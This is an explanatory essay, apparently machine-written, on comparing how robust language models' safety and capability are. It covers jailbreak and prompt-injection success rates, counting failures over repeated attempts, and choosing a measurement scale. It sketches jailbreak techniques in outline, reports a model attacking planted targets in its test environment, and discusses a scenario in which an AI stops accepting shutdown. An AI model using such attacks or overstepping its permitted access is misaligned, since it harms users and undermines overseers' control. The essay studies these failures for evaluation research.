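# Measuring the robustness of safety and capability on a common scale

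## The claimed asymmetry and the two ways of testing

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of writing to produce text and, increasingly, to carry out tasks on a computer. Its developers want both capability and safety behavior, which are partly separate. Capability is what the model can do correctly when asked, such as solving a maths problem. Safety behavior is what developers train the model to do or decline for safety's sake, which in most tests means refusing harmful requests. Robustness is how well either of these holds when the input or the model changes in a way that should not matter. For example, reordering the sentences of a maths problem does not change the problem, and putting a request for help with a poisoning inside a short story does not change what is being requested.

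Many people who write about AI risk think capability is more robust than safety. They can point to models that solve very hard problems but that users can trick into giving help the models should refuse. However, the evidence that models are capable and the evidence that they can be tricked come from different kinds of test. The general idea began as an argument about future systems, before most of this evidence existed.

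### Two claims about generalization

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), argued that capabilities generalize further than alignment, which roughly means that a system aims at what its makers want. His main reason is that the world has one consistent structure, so very different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, much as different sums about apples teach the same arithmetic. Soares calls this an attractor well and holds that nothing comparable pulls a system's aims toward its makers' aims: "There's no analogous alignment well to slide into." He draws an analogy to evolution, in which natural selection favored apes that left more descendants, and the resulting humans can fly to the Moon but also invented condoms. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions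 helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps "acting aligned".

The AI researcher Beren Millidge took the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Millidge's main reason is that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Reward models, the components that score a language model's answers during training, work well even though they are often small additions to a much larger model. Millidge also argues that language models pick up a fair understanding of human values from ordinary text, because people often write about values. Finally, a system that is unsure whether something is good can assume that it is bad and mostly do fine, but there is no such simple rule for acting skillfully under uncertainty.

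These claims conflict less than their titles suggest. Millidge is mostly discussing whether a system can tell good outcomes from bad ones, while Soares is discussing what a system will pursue once it is very capable. A system could judge every moral dilemma correctly and still pursue something else. Soares makes this point in a footnote, which says that good performance on moral dilemmas is no reassurance. Millidge concedes that it is unclear how training instills values in an agent, and that a reward model may have weaknesses that another system could find by optimizing against it. So even the optimistic position is compatible with safety that works well on ordinary inputs but fails when something searches for weaknesses.

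"Generalizes further" is also ambiguous. It can mean that skills keep working in a wider range of situations than good conduct does, or that ordinary training reliably produces general skills but does not reliably produce good aims. Only the first reading is about robustness in the sense used here, and tests on present models can address it more directly than the second.

### How the tests work

A capability benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In the simplest case, a tester gives the model 500 maths problems with known answers and reports the share it gets right. The problems may be extremely hard, but nobody has altered them to make this particular model fail.

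The simplest safety benchmark looks much the same. The tester sends the model a list of harmful requests, such as requests for instructions on making a poison, and reports how often it refuses. A model could score perfectly by refusing everything, so testers usually add harmless requests on sensitive topics and count how often the model wrongly refuses those, which is called over-refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes both measures. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests at release.) Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Anthropic had reported that the earlier Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses to such requests and some of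 the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

Most of the safety results that people quote in this debate come from attacks such as jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input built to make a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker might present the request as fiction, split it into innocent-looking pieces, or have another model write and revise hundreds of versions. A perturbation is any change to the input or the model that should not matter, whether or not someone chose it to cause failure, so jailbreaks and spelling mistakes both count.

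Distribution shift is a related but different idea. It is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it now receives. A model trained mainly on English conversations undergoes a shift when a company uses it on a Finnish database, even though nobody is trying to make it fail. Soares's argument is about an enormous shift, in which a system moves into domains far outside its training. Jailbreaks usually involve some shift too, since attackers look for unusual inputs, but the attackers are also searching for the worst case.

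Testers summarize attacks with an attack success rate, the share of attack goals that a judge considers reached. The judge is the person or program that decides whether an output counts as a failure, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. Current tests can involve hundreds of thousands of attempts. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a June 2026 study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, researchers generated that many by running four families of automated attack against Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. They counted an apparent success only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

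The number of attempts also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. On 1,810 attacks collected by the testing company Gray Swan, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker gets 15 attempts at each scenario and needs only one to succeed. Evaluators don't routinely give a model 15 tries at a maths problem and mark it wrong if any of them fails.

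### Four kinds of result

Sorting tests by what they measure and by where their inputs come from gives four cells. The examples are all from 2026.

| | Untouched inputs | Inputs chosen to cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Most capability benchmarks. OpenAI reports 64.7 out of 100 for Astra on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' tasks, against 60.5 for Sol. | Few tests. OpenAI measures factual errors on conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models. |
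| **Safety behavior** | Plain harmful requests, as in the card from Anthropic; also a simulation by OpenAI of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, checked for misconduct. | Jailbreaks and prompt injections, including the 8.5% and 27.0% that OpenAI reports for injection. |

The familiar comparison is between the top left cell and the bottom right. These cells differ in both the behavior being tested and how the inputs were chosen. If a model does well in the top left cell and badly in the bottom right, the cause may be that safety behavior is fragile, that attackers are good at finding failures of any kind, or some of each.

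A little notation makes the gap visible. Let *C*₀ be the failure rate for capability on untouched inputs and *C*₁ the rate under attack, and let *S*₀ and *S*₁ be the same two rates for safety behavior. The claim that safety is less robust is a claim about two changes:

*S*₁ − *S*₀ > *C*₁ − *C*₀

The diagonal comparison uses only *S*₁ and *C*₀. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 5% of maths problems wrong, helps with 1% of plain harmful requests, and helps with 30% of them under attack. Safety has worsened by 29 percentage points. If an equally determined attacker could raise the maths errors to 10%, capability has worsened by only 5 points and the claim looks right. If the attacker could raise them to 60%, capability has worsened by 55 points and the claim looks backwards. The diagonal comparison gives 5% and 30% in both cases, so distinguishing them requires *C*₁, which usually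 goes unreported. *C*₁ is unlikely to equal *C*₀, since capabilities also break under attack.

The contents pages of Anthropic's card show how lopsided the usual practice is. Headings for robustness testing, external red teaming (in which outsiders search for failures) and prompt injection all fall under cybersecurity and agentic safety. The capabilities chapter covers many subjects, including coding, mathematics, computer use, legal work, health and protein design, but has no heading for attacks. Public announcements widen the gap because they favor best cases. The achievements in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) include putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours. One such success is enough to show that a capability exists, just as one successful jailbreak is enough to show that a safeguard can fail.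 Both inferences are fine, but we learn very little about which behavior is more robust by comparing them.

### Exceptions and awkward cases

The right-hand column of the table mixes inputs that an attacker wrote with inputs that a tester selected because models handle them badly. The flagged conversations in the capability row are of the second kind. Users found the errors during ordinary use, and OpenAI collected the conversations because they were prone to error. The company warns that error rates on them will be much higher than in normal traffic. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark for harmful requests in a similar way, by picking real conversations that existing models were not yet handling well.

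Selection of this kind also distorts comparisons between models. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by having attacker models break earlier GPT models, and says that it therefore expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to have lower refusal rates on it. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra had not trained on that attacker's prompts, but the older models are still at a disadvantage. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on a separate set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for Sol. That comparison may have the same problem if the company assembled those tests in a similar way. Astra is probably more robust, since it also did better against attackers that adapt to its replies, but it is harder to say by how much.

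Difficulty is different from tampering. For one test, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Astra did this legitimately in 1.3% of runs. A score that low shows the limit of an ability, but it doesn't measure whether an ability the model does have would fail under pressure. To measure that, a tester must start with tasks the model normally gets right.

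The ExploitGym test also measured both rows of the table, skill and restraint, on the same inputs in each run. OpenAI had planted a second, easier flag in the surrounding test equipment, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. Nearly every run failed on skill, so there is no fall in capability to compare with the fall in restraint, but the design suits the question better than most of what is in either card.

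Some tests also fit more than one row of the table, so the placement of a few results will always be arguable. OpenAI describes HealthBench as an evaluation of both performance and safety, since a wrong answer to a medical question can be incompetent and dangerous. Likewise, an agent that obeys an injected instruction may have failed to protect its user and failed to do its job.

### Why the comparison matters

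When a system meets a situation unlike anything in its training, its skill and its restraint may fail together, in which case it may do damage but is unlikely to do so competently. Soares has in mind the much more worrying case in which the skill survives and the restraint does not. In one illustration from that essay, an imaginary company trains its AI in games and simulations to follow instructions, accept being switched off and answer moral questions correctly, and decides that alignment was easy. The system's abilities then leap ahead, and its habits of accurate thinking carry over to the new domains but its acceptance of shutdown does not.

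No test on today's models can reproduce that leap, but people still draw conclusions about generalization from the tests they can run. OpenAI treats Astra's improvement against unfamiliar attackers as promising evidence that robustness generalizes, but warns in the same card that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability elsewhere. Pessimists treat successful jailbreaks as a sign that safety training is shallow. Whether a jailbreak supports conclusions about a system's aims is itself contested. Anyone drawing such conclusions should at least have a measured difference between safety and capability to explain, and the diagonal comparison does not provide one.

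Such a measurement requires a consistent way to count failures, because one tester allows a single attempt and another allows 15, and because a fall from 99% is hard to compare with a fall from 60%. It also requires deciding what counts as the same disturbance for a refusal and for a maths problem, so that neither faces a stronger attacker. If safety behavior still falls further under those conditions, what does the remaining difference mean?

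## Counting failures: one attempt or many

Suppose a model answers maths questions correctly 98% of the time and refuses harmful requests 98% of the time. If a tester tries each item once, the model fails on 2% of the questions and 2% of the requests. If the tester tries each item 50 times and counts it as a failure when any response is bad, the model fails on 64% of each, assuming the tries are independent. The two behaviors are equally robust, but reports usually give the single-attempt figure for capability and the many-attempt figure for safety, so a reader sees 2% beside 64% and concludes that safety is far more fragile.

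Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that benchmarks for AI agents typically report one accuracy figure from one run. OpenAI's prompt injection rates for Astra and Sol, by contrast, allow 15 attempts.

### The formulas

Let *p* be the chance that the model fails on a single try. The one-attempt rate is simply *p*. The chance of getting through *k* independent tries without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the any-attempt rate, the share of items that fail at least once in *k* tries, is

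1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.02 this gives 18% for 10 tries, 26% for 15, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100.

Capability researchers have two measures of their own for repeated tries. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. If *q* is the chance of success on one try, then for independent tries

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

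pass^k = *q*^*k*

The any-attempt failure rate is 1 − pass^k. An attacker succeeds when the model fails, so an attack success rate over *k* tries is also the attacker's pass@k.

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because a company needs an agent that handles the same request properly every time. It also gives a way to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* runs at a task, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes:

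pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With 18 successes in 20 runs, the estimated chance of succeeding five times in a row is 55%. Raising the observed 90% to the fifth power would give 59%, but that method gives slightly too high an estimate on average. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), and testers average both estimates over all tasks.

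All-wordings accuracy, which applies the strict rule to rewording, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every tested wording. If a model had an independent 98% chance of answering each of ten wordings correctly, its all-wordings accuracy would be 82%. As with repeated tries, the result depends on how many wordings the tester uses. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), increasing the number of wordings from one to 11 lowered the average worst score of Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model, from 29 to 9 and raised its average best score from 29 to 55.

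### When the same items keep failing

The 64% in the opening example depends on every item carrying the same 2% risk. Suppose instead that the model always fails on 2% of the items and never fails on the rest. The one-attempt rate is still 2%, but the any-attempt rate is 2% as well, however many times the tester tries. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. In general, if item *i* fails with chance *p*ᵢ, the any-attempt rate is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k* over the items, which can be far lower than the formula gives for the average *p*. These invented cases all have the same one-attempt rate:

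| Where the failures are | Fail on one attempt | Fail at least once in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Every item fails 2% of the time | 2% | 64% |
| A fifth of items fail 10% of the time | 2% | 20% |
| 4% of items fail half the time | 2% | 4% |
| 2% of items fail every time | 2% | 2% |

The same uncertainty applies when converting a rate over many attempts into a rate for one attempt. The 27.0% that OpenAI reports for Sol over 15 attempts could come from a risk of about 2.1% per attempt, spread evenly over the scenarios, or from attacks that always work on 27% of scenarios and never work on the others. The figure to compare with a one-attempt error rate in maths could therefore be 2.1%, 27% or something in between.

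*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how failures cluster when nobody is attacking the model. Larsen gave four small open models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. An AI judge labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Most requests got the same label every time, but 18% to 28%, depending on the model, got more than one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the unstable requests, those where fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label, were mostly of particular kinds. They included nearly 90% of the copyright requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests.

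Larsen's figures imply that about 6% of all responses complied fully, and that about 13% of request-model pairs produced at least one such response in 20 tries. Retrying therefore roughly doubled the failure rate. If every pair had carried the same 6% risk, about 70% would have failed at least once, more than ten times the single-try rate. Retrying was still very effective for requests that ever got full compliance, which needed a median of only two tries. However, these were small models answering plain requests, and stronger models under attack may behave differently.

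Success rates for repeated attacks on larger models are also lower than the simple formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% would give a similar rate after ten, 38%, but 99% after 100. VentureBeat reported a larger shortfall from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Eight independent attempts at 17.8% would reach 79%. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack failed in all 200 attempts.

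Much of the shortfall is what one would expect if some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Some of it may also arise because an attacker's later attempts resemble the earlier ones. Attackers who learn from the model's replies reduce the shortfall, because their chance of success rises with each attempt.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the shape of these curves for both capability and safety. They reanalyzed repeated attempts by the Pythia models at 128 maths problems and repeated jailbreak attempts against several leading models on 159 harmful prompts. For any one problem or prompt, the chance that every try failed shrank exponentially with the number of tries, just as the formula predicts. The average success rate over all items improved much more slowly. In most cases its negative logarithm followed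 a power law, *ak*^(−*b*), because a few items had a tiny chance of success on each try and needed very many tries.

Suppose the chance of breaking a prompt in one try is 50% on average. If every prompt has exactly that chance, about one in 10^15 remains unbroken after 50 tries. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share that remains unbroken after *k* tries is 1/(*k* + 1), or about 2% after 50. Schaeffer and colleagues also found an exception, Llama 3 8B. Attacks broke every prompt within the number of tries allowed, and the model's average attack success rose faster than a power law.

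Converting a one-attempt rate into an any-attempt rate, or the reverse, requires knowing how the failures are spread over the items. The work on maths problems shows that retrying affects measurements of capability as well as safety.

### Scoring capability the way attackers score safety

Some capability tests now repeat each task often enough to apply both rules to the same runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked whether the company's records ended up exactly as they should. Nobody was trying to make the agents fail. The failure rates below are calculated from the paper's counts of tasks that a model always, sometimes or never completed.

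| Model | Fails on one attempt | Fails at least once in 20 | Fails all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 52.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.6% | 74.8% | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 54.4% | 29.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 42.6% | 86.6% | 6.1% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, are nearly tied on one attempt, but Kimi-K3's results vary much more between runs. Astra got the same result in all 20 runs on 378 of the 507 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 99. A developer advertising Kimi-K3 could say that it fails on 6% of tasks if it gets 20 tries. Under the attackers' rule, which counts a task as failed if any run fails, the same runs give a failure rate of 87%. Comparing that 87% with a one-attempt refusal rate would make capability look less robust than safety.

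The table shows that capability can look very bad under a counting rule that people normally apply only to safety. It doesn't show how a skill with 98% reliability would do, since these tasks are hard and some runs failed because of technical errors such as a broken connection.

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency more directly. If a model succeeds at a task with frequency *q*, they compute (2*q* − 1)², which is 1 if the result is always the same and 0 if the model succeeds half the time. They ran 15 models five times per task on two agent benchmarks and found low to modest consistency throughout. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

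### When to report the best case or the worst

Capability testing often takes a model's best result from several attempts, as pass@k does. This suits tasks where someone can easily tell a good answer from a bad one. A programmer with reliable automatic tests, for example, can discard 49 broken programs and keep the one that works. The best result is also the right one to report when the question is whether a model can do something at all, which matters a great deal if that ability is dangerous. It is misleading when the user cannot pick out the right answer, as when a patient asks about a drug dose, gets one reply and has to rely on it.

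Testers can also take the best result across different wordings of an instruction, instead of across repeated tries. *State of What Art?* (2024) recommends this for developers who will build a product around one fixed instruction, since they can ship the wording that works best. That wording may have scored well partly by luck, so developers should check it on fresh examples. For describing a model in general, the paper recommends the average over wordings.

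Safety testing usually counts the worst result from repeated attempts, which makes sense when an attacker can retry easily and needs to succeed only once. An attacker who gets working instructions for a weapon after 49 refusals has still succeeded. Such a test should allow about as many attempts as real attackers get, because a rate measured over 200 attempts is of little use for judging a service that suspends an account after five.

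For many safety failures, though, the one-attempt rate is the right measure of harm, as long as the test items resemble the real conversations. A model that gives harmful advice in 2% of a million ordinary conversations does so 20,000 times, whether or not the failures are concentrated in a few topics. But an average can hide how bad the worst failures are. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would get a good average. They are discussing harmful mistakes in normal operation, without an attacker.

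Measuring the worst case can make sense for capability too. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it works alone. So the choice between best and worst case should depend on who gets to retry, whether anyone can catch a mistake, and how much harm one failure does. A maths error in an unattended payment system should perhaps be counted more strictly than a rude reply to a chatbot user.

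Some developers now publish more than one count. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* describes how Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments, with ten injection attempts in each. The 31.5% is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The system card also gives the share of environments in which at least one succeeded. Together, the two figures give readers some idea of how much the failures cluster in particular environments.

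### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats these differences as part of a more general problem with comparing attack success rates. It borrows a distinction from statistics between an estimate, the number a test produces, and an estimand, the quantity that number is meant to estimate. Stating the estimand for an attack success rate means saying what counts as success, which population of harmful goals the test items represent, what the attacker is allowed to do, and how the tester combines several attempts at one goal.

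A comparison is worth making only if the estimands are themselves comparable, a condition that Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Their example comes from medicine. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old drug survive for three, the new drug may or may not be better, and enrolling more patients won't settle it. (The numbers must also be valid measurements of their estimands, which depends partly on the errors that judges make.)

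Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in published research. Huang and colleagues (2023) compared two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. For the first method, they generated 392 responses to each harmful prompt and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one for the judge. For the second, they generated a single response. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries have a 98% chance of at least one success. The first method may still be better, but we can't tell from this comparison. The second method had also produced 500 candidate inputs for each prompt along the way, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest it would be fairer to count that method as successful if any of 392 of those inputs worked.

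They then repeated part of the experiment, sampling 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under a range of output settings. The one-attempt rate stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all the settings, but the any-attempt rate rose considerably under those that made output more random. Under those settings, many prompts became less likely to succeed on a given try, but fewer had practically no chance of succeeding. The table of invented cases shows the same effect, where spreading the failures over more items raises the any-attempt rate without changing the one-attempt rate.

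Two figures that both take the best of 50 can still measure different quantities. Suppose an attacker has ten inputs, and each works on a different tenth of the goals. The best single input has a success rate of 10%, but if the attacker may use a different input for each goal, the rate is 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use the name "Top-1" for both. The distinction also affects comparisons with capability, because a developer who reports the score of the best wording has normally used that wording for all the questions, while an attacker can usually choose a new input for each goal.

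Repeatedly sampling responses to an unmodified prompt can work nearly as well as the best jailbreak method. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, counting a method as successful on a prompt if any of about 50 attempts worked. As a baseline, they tried each unmodified prompt once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 0.31, the best method reached 0.88, and most of the others stayed below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from the same model to each of the same 160 unmodified prompts, the success rate was 0.83.

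The 0.83 and 0.88 are not exactly comparable because they come from different judges. The 0.83 is also not a rate of dangerous help, because many of the prompts are not very harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and complying with only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate the relevant company's policy. The original jailbreak rates have the same problem, since they come from the same prompts.

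This result affects any claim about how far safety falls under attack, measured as *S*₁ − *S*₀, the failure rate under attack minus the failure rate on untouched inputs. Taking *S*₁ from about 50 tries and *S*₀ from one gives a fall of 0.88 − 0.31, or 57 percentage points. With 50 tries for both, the fall is about 5 points, so most of the 57 points come from retrying. The same correction applies to capability. If an attack on a model's maths gets 50 tries at each question, the baseline should be the share of untouched questions the model gets wrong at least once in 50 tries.

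## Putting two different falls on one scale

Suppose a disturbance lowers a model's accuracy on maths problems from 90% to 80% and its refusal rate on harmful requests from 99% to 95%, with one attempt per item. Accuracy fell by more percentage points, 10 compared with 4. But wrong answers only doubled, from 10% to 20%, while failures to refuse rose fivefold, from 1% to 5%. Both comparisons are correct, but they support opposite conclusions about which behavior is more robust.

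### Four scales, two answers

| Scale | Accuracy | Refusal | Which fell more | Failures to refuse after an equal fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 10 | 4 | Capability | 11% |
| Share of successes lost | 11.1% | 4.0% | Capability | 12% |
| Growth in failures | 2 times | 5 times | Safety | 2% |
| Log-odds lost | 0.81 | 1.65 | Safety | 2.2% |

The log-odds of a success rate *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They are 0 at 50% and grow without limit as *p* approaches 100%, so the fall from 99% to 95% (4.60 to 2.94) is about twice as large as the fall from 90% to 80% (2.20 to 1.39). The last column shows what refusal would be after a fall equal to the fall in accuracy. The invented model ended with 5% failures, much better than 11% but much worse than 2%.

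Collecting more data would not resolve this. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, explains that two influences can add together on one scale but appear to interact on another. The claim that a disturbance harms safety more than capability is a claim about an interaction, so it depends on the scale used, and there should be a reason for choosing that scale.

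Percentage points are suitable for measuring the amount of harm, because a fall of four points means four more failures per hundred requests, whatever the starting rate. But using them to measure robustness means assuming that a disturbance adds the same number of failures per hundred items at every starting rate. That cannot be true near the limits, since a behavior that already fails 95% of the time can fall by only five more points.

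Ratios of failure rates suit questions about relative risk, such as whether an incident-response team will need five times the staff. They stop working when the starting rate is high, because five times a 30% failure rate would be 150%. Huitfeldt (2022) points out in *Mindel C. Sheps* that the ratio also depends on whether one counts failures or successes. The same change in refusal is a fivefold rise in failures and a 4% loss of successes.

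In *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) defend a rule that Sheps, a physician and biostatistician, proposed in 1958. The rule compares rates of the bad outcome when a treatment lowers risk, and rates of escaping that outcome when a treatment raises risk. The second comparison corresponds to the share of successes lost. Their example is penicillin, which causes a severe allergic reaction in some patients. If susceptibility is equally common among patients with high and low risk from other causes, the drug will harm the same share of those who would otherwise have been fine. By this rule, capability fell more in the maths example, because the disturbance ruined 11.1% of the answers that would have been right and only 4.0% of the refusals.

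The rule fits some disturbances of language models well. If a faulty connection garbles one message in ten, it will probably spoil about the same share of correct answers and of refusals. But the argument depends on two assumptions, that the disturbance is equally likely to undo any success, however secure, and that it never turns a failure into a success. An attacker who looks for weak spots violates the first assumption, and rewording a question can easily violate the second.

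Log-odds fit a different model, in which every success has some margin and the disturbance reduces all the margins by the same amount. The change in log-odds is also the same size whether one counts successes or failures. Log-odds are probably the best default for behaviors with very different starting rates, but that is a judgment about how disturbances usually work. A report should always show the raw rates too.

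The best remedy is to start both behaviors at the same rate, so that the tester doesn't have to choose a scale. If the tester picks maths problems and harmful requests that the model handles correctly 95% of the time, whichever behavior ends lower has fallen further on all four scales.

It also helps to follow individual items, because a fall from 90 correct answers to 80 could mean that ten answers became wrong, or that 15 became wrong and five became right. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes such cases with a paired measure, log((*a* + 0.5)/(*b* + 0.5)), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of items that changed in each direction. The measure is 3.0 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, although the net fall is the same.

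### Effective robustness

Researchers in image classification faced the problem of unequal starting points some years earlier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models trained to label photographs. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a new set of photographs, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but it lost 14 points while the first lost five.

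Their solution was to ask how far a model with a given starting accuracy normally falls. They plotted standard models' accuracy on the original photographs against accuracy on the new ones, using log-odds scales, and fitted a line. Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies on the old and new photographs, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy the line predicts. Most methods claimed to improve robustness gave little or no gain by this measure on naturally occurring changes. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes helped, though one of the better results was a gain of only 2.1 points.

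A model can have a high ρ and still perform poorly. Models trained to withstand tampering with individual pixels averaged 6.7 points above the line on a test using neighboring video frames. But among models of one common design, ResNet-50, robustness methods lowered accuracy on the same test by 8.5 points on average. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in acc₂ that a method causes. A language model that refuses few harmful requests to begin with could likewise look robust.

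These studies also provide evidence for the log-odds scale. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) compared straight-line fits on two standard image collections. Percentages already fitted well, with R² values of 0.981 and 0.984 (1 would be a perfect fit), and log-odds raised them to 0.998 and 0.996. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similarly tight lines across many kinds of shift on the closely related probit scale, which is based on the normal distribution, but it also found exceptions. Among models that detected tumors with 95% accuracy in tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relationship stays curved even on a probit scale when the data contain misleading cues that happen to go with the right answer.

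One could use many language models to draw such a line for refusal and another for maths. This would show whether a particular model's safety is unusually fragile for its starting refusal rate. It would not show whether safety is generally more fragile than capability, because each model is compared only with the typical fall for that behavior. If every model lost half its refusals and a tenth of its correct answers, a typical model would have an effective robustness of zero on both.

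### Guessing, ceilings and difficulty

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing will score about 25%. The usual correction is (*p* − *g*)/(1 − *g*), where *p* is the model's score and *g* is the chance of guessing correctly. A fall from 90% to 80% becomes a fall from 86.7% to 73.3%, which increases the drop from 10 points to 13.3 and the loss in log-odds from 0.81 to 0.86. Maths problems that require a written number need almost no correction. Refusal has no fixed guessing rate, but a model can refuse harmful requests without recognizing them if it refuses a lot of requests in general.

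Scores near 100% cause more trouble because a real loss of robustness may not appear at all if the benchmark is so easy that even a weakened model would pass it. In simulations, *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* found that as more scores reach the limit of the scale, the measured difference between two groups shrinks toward zero and its confidence interval narrows. A real loss of robustness can therefore look small and precisely measured.

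Log-odds spread out high scores, but they also magnify noise. On a test of 1,000 requests, going from one failure to two changes the log-odds by 0.69, while going from 500 failures to 501 changes them by 0.004. With no failures the log-odds are infinite, so researchers often add half a failure and half a success to the counts. A perfect score then has log-odds of 5.3 on a test of 100 items and 7.6 on a test of 1,000, so the size of any fall from a perfect score depends partly on the length of the test.

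Average scores also conceal how hard the items are. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the difficulty of each item together with the ability of each test-taker. In the version that researchers have applied to safety tests, the chance that a model with ability θ passes an item is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *b* is the item's difficulty and *a*, its discrimination, controls how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. For harmful requests, "ability" means a tendency to respond safely. Suppose *a* is 1 and a disturbance lowers θ by one unit. The pass rate on an item four units below the model's ability drops from 98% to 95%, but on an item exactly at its ability it drops from 50% to 27%. On a test made up equally of the two, the log-odds of the average score fall by only 0.6. So if the maths test has more borderline items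 than the refusal test, accuracy will fall further even when the disturbance reduces both abilities equally.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used this method to separate models with nearly perfect scores. On a set of 1,000 hostile dialogues written by people, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with scores such as 0.957 and 0.999 could be nearly five units apart. Those scores correspond to about 43 failures and one failure, so the ranking near the top depends on very few responses.

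In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the same model to eight benchmarks and 192 language models. Adding a term for guessing improved the fit on only one benchmark, and only by the more lenient of two criteria. They also tested the effect of a deliberate disturbance, an instruction telling each language model that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. This raised estimated ability on one refusal benchmark by a median of 1.69 units.

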